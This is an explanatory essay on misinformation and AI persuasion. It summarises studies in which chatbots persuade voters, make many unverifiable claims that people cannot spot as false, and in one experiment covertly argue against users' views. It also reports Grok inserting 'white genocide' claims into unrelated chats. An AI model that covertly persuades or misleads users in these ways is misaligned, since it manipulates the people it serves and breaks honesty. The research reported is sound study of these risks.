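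Whether concentrated exposure is reassuring depends on the harm. A false story that reaches 1% of voters, most of them already committed to one side, can hardly swing an election unless it is very close, but a few thousand people are enough for a riot. CREST's *Psychological interventions to combat misinformation* cites evidence that misinformation contributed to vaccine hesitancy, the persecution of minorities and the 2021 storming of the US Capitol. It also acknowledges that effects on behaviour are hard to measure, partly because seeing a false claim once may have no effect. Budak and colleagues want platforms to focus on the people who see the most false and extremist content.

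### When people doubt true news

Concern about false news can itself do harm if it makes people doubt accurate reports. In the studies that Pfänder and Altay pooled, people already doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, according to research cited by Budak and colleagues.

Bayes' rule shows how overestimating the share of news that is false could affect a sensible reader. Suppose readers find true stories convincing three times as often as false ones. A reader who thinks that 5% of news is false starts with odds of 19 to 1 that a story is true and, after finding it convincing, ends with odds of 57 to 1, or 98%. A reader who thinks that 65% is false starts with odds of 35 to 65 and ends at 62%. The two readers are equally good at judging stories, but the second will seriously doubt a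 lot of accurate news.

Evidence that false news itself causes this distrust is limited. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, reading one false article did not lower people's opinion of the media. The mere presence of misinformation could still reduce public trust, especially when commentators exaggerate how much there is. If so, people who warn the public about false news should say how common it is as well as how harmful it can be.

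### Persuasion by chatbots

Unlike a headline, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the US, Canada and Poland in which AI persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of people raised agreement, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how many more points AI achieved:

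| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

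These experiments measured agreement with policies, not belief in particular facts, but they give some reason to worry that people believe false claims too. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when they were being misled. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

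AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

Most of the change in attitudes faded. Among people surveyed again a median of ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

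### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Participants in these experiments were paid to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight more weeks.

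For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in support. The 1-point shift has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could be zero.

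One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. But this explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. If all the effect came from those people, it averaged 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert messages were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

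Timing probably exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately after it ended, but many of the covert messages were days or weeks old when they measured their effect. If the 21-point shift faded as much as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured ten months later, about 3 points would remain.

Covert persuasion also hurts the company that tries it. Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Less subtle attempts are easier to notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and the press soon reported it.

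Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues or in a prominent election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Even a 1-point shift could matter in a close election if a widely used chatbot pushed all its users in the same direction.

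During the 2026 midterm campaign, chatbots had few chances to do this. About 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' platform concerned the midterms. In the last week of September, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and about one conversation in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote. These figures don't measure how much the answers influenced people who raised the subject.
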